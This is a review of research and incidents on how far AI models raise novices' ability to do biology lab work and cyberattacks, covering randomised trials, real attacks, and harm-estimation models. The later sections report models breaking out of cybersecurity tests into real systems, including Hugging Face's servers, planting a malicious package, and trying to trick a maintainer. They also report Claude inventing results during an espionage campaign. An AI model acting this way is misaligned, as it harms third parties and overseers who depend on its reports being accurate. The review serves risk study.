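*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial, in which 153 people spent eight weeks in a laboratory between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

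The group with models could use any of the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. Participants worked alone, with goals but no instructions, in a laboratory that had the equipment and low-risk materials they needed. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

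Three of the five tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) formed the "core sequence", which models the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered completion of all three as their main measure before the trial began.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
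| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Pipetting (a preliminary task) | 82% | 78% |
| RNA measurement (an additional task) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a P value of 0.059, but this was from a test for a benefit only. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double the P value. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference in cell culture was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. That result is weaker evidence, because the researchers compared several tasks and because leaving out people who dropped out can upset the balance created by random assignment.

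The group with models also finished cell culture about six days sooner on average. The researchers compared how many people in each group reached each of 22 intermediate stages, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late stage has already passed the earlier ones, but they suggest that models helped people start tasks and get further into them.

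Even the nine people who completed the core sequence did not make a virus from scratch. Participants did not have to use the product of one task in the next, obtain materials, or set up a laboratory. In this report's terms, each of the nine had three component successes, but the trial did not test end-to-end completion.

### What the main result rules out

People with models completed the core sequence 0.79 times as often as people without them. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. With two more successes, the group with models would have had the higher success rate.

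The trial provides evidence against very large effects. If the internet group's true success rate was 6.6%, the top of the interval implies a rate of about 17% with models. A standard calculation gives tighter limits for the difference between the groups, about −10 to +7 percentage points. Mid-2025 models therefore probably didn't raise the share of novices who completed the core tasks by as much as 10 percentage points under these conditions.

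The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) what the trial would find. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median prediction was a success rate of 12% without models and 27% with them. That gain of 15 percentage points is well outside what the trial found. But 27% is 2.25 times 12%, and that ratio is inside the trial's confidence interval, so the trial doesn't rule out that models more than doubled a small chance of success.

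The forecasters' errors help explain why the trial was so imprecise. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but far fewer people succeeded in either group. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues then combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which gives a more favourable picture.

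| Estimate | Success with models ÷ success without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, estimated from all five tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The often-quoted figure of 1.4 comes from the estimate for a typical task, which implies about an 86% probability of some benefit. The pooled estimates use much more of the data, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and it assumes that results on one task help predict results on the others. That assumption is reasonable for related laboratory skills, but the models didn't help with cloning, which shows that the effect may vary a good deal.

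Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, puts the average novice's uplift between 0.69 and 2.4. This is the pooled range for the core sequence, but it appears directly after the observed success rates, which have a much wider interval, so the intervals are easy to mix up.

### Why the computer results did not carry over

The laboratory trial's low statistical power explains why it couldn't confirm a modest benefit, but not why the benefit was smaller than on the computer tasks. If models had multiplied success in the laboratory by three and a half, as they did on the computer tasks, about 23% of the group with models would have completed the core sequence. Both intervals for the core sequence exclude an effect that large.

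The tasks are one likely reason. A computer-based question requires only the right answer, while laboratory work also requires a series of physical actions, any of which can go wrong. These actions can depend on *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if people learn manual techniques better by watching than by reading. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, concludes that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones.

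But part of the failure was intellectual. SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) focuses on choosing the right components and method, a step in the cloning task that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this step as choosing correctly because their requests included the right components, but many had also requested wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 people used the wrong components in their final attempt and another four used the wrong method.

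That left 29 people whose attempts could have worked, of whom 12 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was up to 41%, instead of the 21% from the original count. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the higher rate, about 32% of the group with models would have completed the cloning task instead of 16%. This estimate is probably optimistic, since people who chose well may also have been more careful in the lab.

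Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that wrong advice from models, as well as a lack of manual skill, held the novices back. There is good evidence that the models gave wrong advice, but it is less clear how much difference this made. The internet-only group, which had no model, did about equally well at cloning (18% against 16%). Some of the models' errors may have replaced errors that novices would have made on their own.

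Two SecureBio articles challenge the idea that inexperience is a reliable barrier. In one of them, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that “tacit knowledge” lumps together basic techniques, which people can learn in weeks, and expert judgement, which takes years. The trial partly supports them. Its designers had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on tacit skill, yet 55% of the novices managed it without a model. But Jia and colleagues draw much of their evidence from biology graduates and student competitors, most of whom had teachers. The low success rates on the other core tasks suggest that the work is harder for novices who have only eight weeks and no teacher.

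How people used the models also matters. Unlike the experts who write benchmark questions, novices may leave out details that a model needs or fail to recognise a bad answer. In the Active Site trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

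### The Los Alamos pilot

An earlier, much smaller trial produced results more favourable to the model, but they are weak evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience a harmless three-day laboratory task. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five had the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

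After a second attempt, the model group's total was four out of five. The paper reports three out of five for the control group but describes only two successes, one on each attempt. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, so the final totals don't measure what people could do without that help.

The pilot is more useful for its observations of how people worked. In preparatory work, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could take video and audio, and it repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, points out that such a confident error can waste hours in a laboratory. The researchers didn't see this problem with o1, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

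Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because easier tasks leave little room to see an improvement. The Active Site trial shows the risk of this advice. If a task is so hard that almost nobody completes it with AI either, the trial will miss a modest benefit. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest dividing the work into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. This would help with both problems.

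### Older models and untrained users

The most obvious objection to the Active Site result is that the trial used older models. It began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of the 39 sessions. Models have improved greatly since. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the errors that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions.

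This is a good reason not to apply the result to current models, but it doesn't show that current models would produce large uplift. Models were already outscoring experts on virology questions in 2025, and most forecasters wrongly expected this to carry over to the laboratory. Better advice removes one cause of failure, but only another trial can show how many people would still fail for other reasons. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected a repeat in 2026 to find a 7% success rate with models, rising to 11% by 2030.

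Critics also object that the participants were unskilled at using AI. They may not have learned from four hours of general training what a model could do in a laboratory, and they could use the models only during sessions. A person set on causing harm could practise for months. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, but this is weak evidence against the objection. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit of using the models more.

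Other features of the trial could have made success easier or harder. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which someone working alone would have to find or build. But they couldn't ask anyone for advice, even on public forums, and they had only 156 hours. These conditions applied to both groups, so they probably affected the overall success rate more than the comparison between the groups. Their effect on the comparison is hard to predict, because a model might help people less if they could also ask an expert, but more if they also had to plan the whole project.

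### Novices or experts

Some critics think the trial studied the wrong people. Someone with partial training can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer, so models should help that person before they help a complete beginner. On this view, by the time a trial finds uplift among novices, models would already be helping people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed. It suggests that the size of the effect may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

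Two past cases give the argument some support. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had graduate degrees in science, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a government biodefence researcher.

The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would want to kill on a huge scale. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of a person among the 200,000 with doctorates in biology. For the two groups to pose the same risk, each malicious expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each malicious novice. That could well be true if a novice's chance is close to zero, but not if a model raises that chance substantially.

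So the dispute depends largely on how likely a novice is to succeed at all, which novice trials help to measure. The arithmetic also assumes that malicious intent is equally common among novices and experts and that everyone works alone. Neither assumption fits Aum Shinrikyo. A trial finding that novices gain little from a model doesn't imply that experts gain little too.

The public laboratory trials described here all used novices. Developers have tested biologists with doctorates, but on written plans. Experts are harder to study because they are scarcer and differ more from one another. One proposed solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks in random order, one with a model and one without. This keeps differences between experts from affecting the comparison, but the two tasks have to be equally hard, and what someone learns from the model in the first task may carry over to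 the second.

### METR's lessons from the trial

METR, one of whose researchers was a senior author of the Active Site trial, argues that trials of this length can't guide the release of each new model, since four leading models came out while this one was running. It proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are still a good guide. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards when a trial has a worrying result. It would not work for a model with public weights, which nobody can recall.

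The trial cost $1.9 million, which is between METR's cost estimates for two leading biology benchmarks, and took a team of four more than a year. METR therefore sees a shortage of skilled organisers as a bigger obstacle than money. But a trial that could answer the remaining question would need roughly 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had. At the success rates Active Site saw, that would give an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate. Giving people more time could reduce the number needed by raising the success rate.

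METR also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, and it warns against treating any trial as conclusive. A trial's result depends on both what the model can do and how well participants use it, so the trial will have underestimated the risk if people later learn to use the same model better or someone builds better tools around it. METR says it doesn't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

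Finally, it recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, and think in advance about which results would require using them. Safeguards can take months to develop, so a company that waited for proof of uplift would be without them in the meantime.

### The randomised cyber trial

The AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a randomised cybersecurity trial between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report that 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted simulated attacks. Half had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The trial included three complete attack sequences, and almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. Most effects of AI access on completion were not statistically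 significant.

On the easiest sequence, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants. AI may therefore narrow the gap between beginners and more skilled people, but the trial had too few participants to establish this. If the two skill groups were the same size, each comparison would involve about 40 people with AI and 40 without, and the margin of error could be up to 22 points either way. Among novices who finished a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast, but this difference was also not statistically significant.

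AI helped novices most with the first questions in each sequence. RAND suggests that it gave them basic skills or the motivation to continue, rather than improving their work throughout. Similarly, in the Active Site trial, models helped more people begin tasks than complete them.

Active Site removed the biology filters for its trial, whereas half of RAND's participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-up requests. RAND's trial therefore measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards, and may understate how much the same models would help without safeguards.

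### "Within reach of novices"

A month after publishing the trial, RAND published a second report with a much more alarming title, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from the earlier trial to Sonnet and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands and work through a task by itself. They tested no new human participants. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process got stuck.

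The claim about novices is an inference from these runs, and a fairly strong one for the challenges themselves, because the agent needed little from its user. In the earlier trial, people had to understand a chatbot's advice and carry it out, and many failed even with eight hours. With an agent, the user mainly has to install the program and describe the goal. Someone who can do that should get a result close to the model's own, as long as the model doesn't refuse.

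But the models in the report were newer and also worked as agents instead of chatbots, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more. The researchers also knew which tool to choose and had a prepared target. In at least one run, an agent saved time by using progress that a different model had already made on the same system, so that run doesn't show what the agent would have done from a fresh start.

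In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices often got less out of models than the models achieved alone, which is another reason for some caution. A randomised trial could give novices the agents and count how many complete the same challenges. The uplift would probably be much greater than in RAND's first trial, because novices can hand nearly all of the work to the agents. This reasoning doesn't apply to the Active Site tasks, where a person still had to do the physical work.

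## What has happened outside tests

The trials in the previous section compared people with and without a model on targets that researchers had prepared. Real attacks lack that comparison, but when they succeed, they are direct evidence of what can happen outside a test. Their targets belong to somebody, defenders may be watching, and the attackers have their own reasons for carrying on or giving up.

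Reports of real attacks almost never include a comparator, since nobody knows what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. They rarely count failures either, so 50 known breaches could be the result of 100 attempts or 100,000. The victims, companies and governments that know the details publish only some of them. A report that attackers used AI may therefore show real-world completion, uplift, or only use, meaning that a model played some part in the attack.

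### A largely automated espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

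Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to breaking in, when to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. In one example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

Anthropic inferred the percentage from the pace, volume and pattern of requests. It measures the model's share of the work rather than how much the outcome depended on the model, since ten minutes spent on a decision can matter more than hours of searching. The group had also built its own software to direct Claude, and Anthropic calls the group well resourced, so the people who did the rest of the work were capable.

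Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. For instance, it reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check all its results, and if they did some of that checking outside Claude, Anthropic's estimate of the human share of the work is too low. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

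Outside critics objected that they could not check the account. The security weblog mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic had shared no technical data for others to investigate. It also asked why a Chinese group would run a secret operation through an American company's product when it had many Chinese models to choose from. One possible reason is that Claude was better at the work, but readers have to take Anthropic's word for who the attackers were and how much the model did. Anthropic has an interest in the story, since the same report presents Claude as crucial for cyber defence, but a company gains little by inventing a failure of its own safeguards.

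If the account is right, people and a model together completed attacks in the real world. The account also gives a rough success rate. If "a handful" means five, the attackers broke into about one target in six. But there is no comparison case, and a well-resourced state group might have broken into the same organisations without Claude, only more slowly. Anthropic also says that less experienced groups can now potentially carry out large attacks of this kind, but a campaign run by capable people is poor evidence of uplift to less skilled ones. RAND's runs with agents, which needed almost no knowledge from the user, are better evidence.

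The misuse that Anthropic sees is usually narrower. Of 832 accounts in the company's data, as summarised by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% used AI to write malware and 6.5% (about 54) used it to help them move through networks they had already entered. These figures don't measure harm, because someone who writes malware with a model may never deploy it, or may deploy it and fail. Mishcon de Reya also notes that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched. The accounts Anthropic catches could therefore overrepresent less careful people.

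### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

For most of 2026, test scores rose much faster than any visible harm. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates by September, but there was still no comparable rise in cyberattacks.

Two months later, on 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining software designed for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The effects ranged from outages to compromised systems, according to Johnson (2026) in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

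The NCSC said that the tools offered "no new capability" to a typical attacker, but also that they contributed to "an uplift in capability". These statements are compatible because making known techniques faster and cheaper to use can lead to more attacks. The NCSC compared the tools with human attackers who lack them, and judged the tools to be faster, cheaper and more thorough. This is an expert judgement that uplift exists, not a measurement of it, and neither Martin nor Johnson reports a figure for its size.

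The NCSC also said that good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This suggests that most of the additional victims had neglected known weaknesses, so the rise is weak evidence of how well AI-assisted attackers do against well-protected organisations. The attacks were also easy to detect, which is consistent with the test results in which newer models had improved far more at breaking in than at evading detection. However, the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

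A case from the security company CrowdStrike comes closer to showing what an agent did by itself. Johnson reports that an attacker picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina and gave an agent only rudimentary instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found a weakness and used it to break in. The account does not cover what happened next. CrowdStrike says it is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents, but it chose this case as an illustration, and there is no count of how often similar instructions failed.

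Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about eight times as many per day. Since these are breaches rather than attempts, they show that somebody completed at least part of an attack. AI's contribution is less certain. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but it would have to have played a part in about seven of every eight October reports to explain the whole rise. If it was involved in only half, the other half would still be about four times the spring's daily rate, and something else would have to explain the rest of the rise. For example, one breach at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

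A before-and-after comparison like this is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But the British and Japanese authorities saw increases in the same months, which makes it less likely that either increase was a quirk of local reporting.

The FBI's warning of 5 December supports a narrower conclusion, that attackers have used AI to target critical infrastructure. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting these sectors around the world since at least October. This doesn't establish how many attackers got in, or whether they would have failed without AI. A warning can prompt organisations to take precautions without answering those questions, but the answers are needed to judge how dangerous the models are.

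### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism's report on Binance's own investigation, the attackers spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal pointed out in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool belonged to Binance. Segal considered this the only new element and said the other steps needed no AI.

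How much of the theft to attribute to AI depends on the measure. AI accounted for only a small share of the steps. But if the thieves could not have finished without the hijacked tool, the entire loss depended on it. Uplift depends on what the thieves would have done if Binance had never installed the tool. They had prepared for months and might well have found another way in. The answers range from almost nothing to $6.3 billion, and the public facts aren't enough to tell which is closest.

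The theft also involves a different risk from the one that capability tests measure. Those tests measure what a model can do for an attacker, whereas Segal argues that a company's own AI gave the attackers something extra to exploit. If a tally of losses from "AI-related attacks" included the theft, it could dwarf every other entry while revealing little about models' offensive skills.

### Agents that left the test

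In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. Nobody had asked the models to attack those systems, so these cases involve no malicious user.

| Who ran or commissioned the test | What the models reached | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face's production servers, and OpenAI's own internal systems | Security teams at both companies noticed |
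| Anthropic | Outside organisations' systems, in four incidents | Anthropic searched its old test records |
| Google | Three companies' systems | Press report four months later |
| AISI | Real people and a public code platform; the most serious attempts failed | AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic |
| Meta | Real-world systems | Meta disclosed it after the OpenAI case |

The OpenAI case went furthest. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that models including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models and datasets, while looking for a solution to a test problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded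 four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets.

Unlike AISI's simulated networks, Hugging Face had active defenders. Its security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion, but only after the models had got deep into the company's systems.

Anthropic's incidents began with simpler break-ins, in which the models used basic techniques and found no complex flaws. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that models had entered the systems of three organisations during six of those runs. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour, and then used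 what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into a third company and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

By the time of the July report, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Some real organisations therefore seem less different from the simulated network than critics assume when they make the common objection that nobody was defending it.

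Google's case resembled Anthropic's. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May because it mistook them for part of the test. Google said that the model stopped once it determined that the companies were real, and that the model caused no damage. Meta said that its models had also hacked real-world systems in testing, according to Axios, but little else about its case is public.

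AISI's *Incident Report* is unusual in counting failed attempts. The institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and trick the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

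Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The difference is probably real, but the runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused what another had left online. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also made the agent believe that the task had no permitted solution. The rates don't show how often the models would behave this way outside this set-up.

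### How complete the accounts are

These incidents became public unevenly. Google confirmed its case in September, four months after it happened. The Wall Street Journal had reported it first, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

Anthropic later corrected its account twice. Its July search had missed a set of records, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July, it had said that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. After a closer analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It admitted that it should not have made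 such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote. METR is to investigate independently.

Outsiders couldn't have found either error, because Anthropic held the records. This is a reason to be cautious about the first account of any incident, even when the company involved hasn't published a second.

### What a breach during a test measures

The incidents show that models can break into some real systems without a person guiding each step. That is true whether or not the models meant to break in, and whether or not anyone benefited. The incidents also disprove critics' claim that models succeed only on networks built for testing.

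The tests went wrong in this way in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This is not the success rate of attempts to break into real systems, because the great majority of the other runs involved no such attempt. That rate can't be calculated from the published numbers.

The models also didn't have to breach any particular organisation. In one incident, Anthropic says, its research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it found and compromised one. That is worrying because an attacker willing to rob anybody could do the same. An attacker who wants to breach a certain hospital or bank can't switch to a weaker target. Better evidence about that kind of attack comes from tests such as Zero Energy, where the model faces one protected network, and from the CrowdStrike case, where a person named the victim.

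The incidents don't measure uplift either, because no attacker was using the models and nobody gave the same targets to people with ordinary tools. Where basic techniques were enough to break into a system, a moderately skilled person might have done it just as easily. This objection is weaker for the OpenAI case, because those models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw, but the case still doesn't show how much the same models would add to what a skilled team can already do.

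The models also ran without the filters that protect released products. Anthropic later tested the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 and found that they would have blocked its three main incidents. Although this was the company's own check, it is a reason not to assume that an ordinary customer could get the same results. The incidents are also not all independent evidence, because both Google's and Anthropic's took place in tests built by Irregular, whose environments mistakenly had internet access.

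Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos regards these events as more about containment than about attackers, and maintains in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the long-standing fundamentals of security still decide the outcome. This is a fair account of how the models got out, since better isolation would have prevented most of the incidents. But it leaves out what the models did once they had access, which is evidence about their propensities as well as their abilities. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Those figures are relevant to the danger of an unsupervised agent, which can cause harm without an attacker.

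### Biological harm

All of these incidents concern computers, and cyberattacks are relatively easy to observe because they are common, they leave records, and many victims have to report them. Public knowledge about AI and biological attacks comes mostly from the tests and trials described earlier. Nobody outside the companies and the authorities can say how often people have asked a model for help with a real attempt. Each developer sees only how people use its own services, the use of a model on a private computer may go unseen, and investigators don't always publish a suspect's conversations.

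Even if every attempt became public and none so far had involved AI, this would be weak evidence that AI has not raised the risk, because serious attempts at biological attack are rare with or without AI. If they happen once every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in three years is 74%. If AI had tripled the rate, the chance would still be 41%. Three years without an attempt would therefore favour "no effect" over "tripled the rate" by less than two to one. It would take about 15 years without an attempt for the evidence to reach 20 to 1, and the models would have changed greatly by then.

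The rate of one in ten years is only an illustration, but less favourable assumptions weaken the evidence further. If only half of all attempts became public, the two chances would be 86% and 64%, which are even harder to tell apart. Someone who began a real project with a 2026 model also might not succeed, or be caught, for years, since most novices in the Active Site trial failed at the core tasks after eight weeks in an equipped laboratory.

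If the police found that a suspect had asked a chatbot about a pathogen, that alone would not show uplift. Investigators would also need evidence that the suspect had been stuck, that the model's answer had solved the problem, and that a search engine or a textbook would not have done the same.

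## Forecasts and models that link test scores to harm

Incident reports are too patchy to show how much harm AI has added so far, and they can't show how much the next model will add. Several research groups have tried to estimate the added harm by combining test scores with other factors that capability tests don't measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack, how well defenders would respond and how much damage a successful attack would do.

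### The terms of the estimate

A simple version of the calculation is:

Expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × share that defenders fail to stop × damage per success

The harm a model adds is this figure with the model minus the figure without it. In an example with invented numbers, criminals attack small businesses, and each successful attack costs the victim $100,000.

| Case | Attempts per year | Chance of success if nobody responds | Share that defenders fail to stop | Harm per year |
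|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | $5 million |
| Model helps attackers | 1,000 | 20% | 50% | $10 million |
| Model also attracts new attackers | 5,000 | 20% | 50% | $50 million |
| Model helps attackers and defenders | 1,000 | 20% | 20% | $4 million |

The same trial result can be consistent with very different changes in harm. Suppose a perfect trial shows that the model doubles an attack's chance of success from 10% to 20%. If nothing else changes, the model adds $5 million of harm a year. If easier attacks attract newcomers, it adds $45 million. If defenders use the model too and stop 80% of attacks instead of 50%, harm falls by $1 million.

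One poorly known term can also account for most of the uncertainty in the answer. Suppose we know three of the terms to within a factor of 1.5 and the fourth only to within a factor of 30. If the errors are independent, the answer is uncertain by a factor of about 32. Knowing the first three terms exactly would only reduce that to 30. If the fourth term were the number of people who would try, better capability tests would hardly improve the estimate.

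### Bottlenecks

A model can help with many stages of an attack without making the attack much easier. Suppose an attack brings in $5,000 but costs $10,000, of which $1,000 is for writing convincing emails and $9,000 is for finding a software flaw. A model that writes the emails for free cuts the cost to $9,000, and the attack still loses money. A model that instead makes finding the flaw 90% cheaper cuts the cost to $1,900, and the attack becomes profitable. Writing the emails is then the new bottleneck, at more than half of the remaining cost.

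Google DeepMind built an evaluation framework around this idea, described in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. They chose seven representative types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown flaws. They identified the costly stages from records of past breaches and expert estimates of what each stage had cost the attackers, then picked 50 unpublished security challenges that tested the skills needed at those stages.

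The model they tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them work on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. These results are now only of historical interest. The model was also allowed just 30 commands per challenge, a very low limit compared with those in more recent tests.

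The framework has lasted better than the score, but its list of bottlenecks needs regular updating. Gemini succeeded on 40% of the challenges that involved avoiding detection and only about 6% of those that involved exploiting flaws. By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on one test of exploiting known flaws but solved only about half of Irregular's evasion challenges. The tests differ, so the scores don't measure the change precisely, but they suggest that evasion may now hold attackers back more than exploitation does. The framework is meant to measure how much money and time AI saves an attacker, but the Gemini results are success rates, and estimating savings from them still takes judgement.

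A more recent model, from John Halstead and Luca Righetti in GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), focuses on a single bottleneck, the rare exploits that let a destructive worm spread by itself through widely used software. They estimate that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits, the added damage could plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. They also asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and forecasters how likely a worm was to cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. The median probability roughly tripled when respondents assumed that the ability to develop such exploits was widely available. The respondents disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most.

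### Expert forecasts of biological risk

Biological attacks are too rare for researchers to estimate most of the terms from past cases, so they have asked experts instead. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. They asked participants for the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached certain levels of ability.

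| What the experts supposed | Median estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
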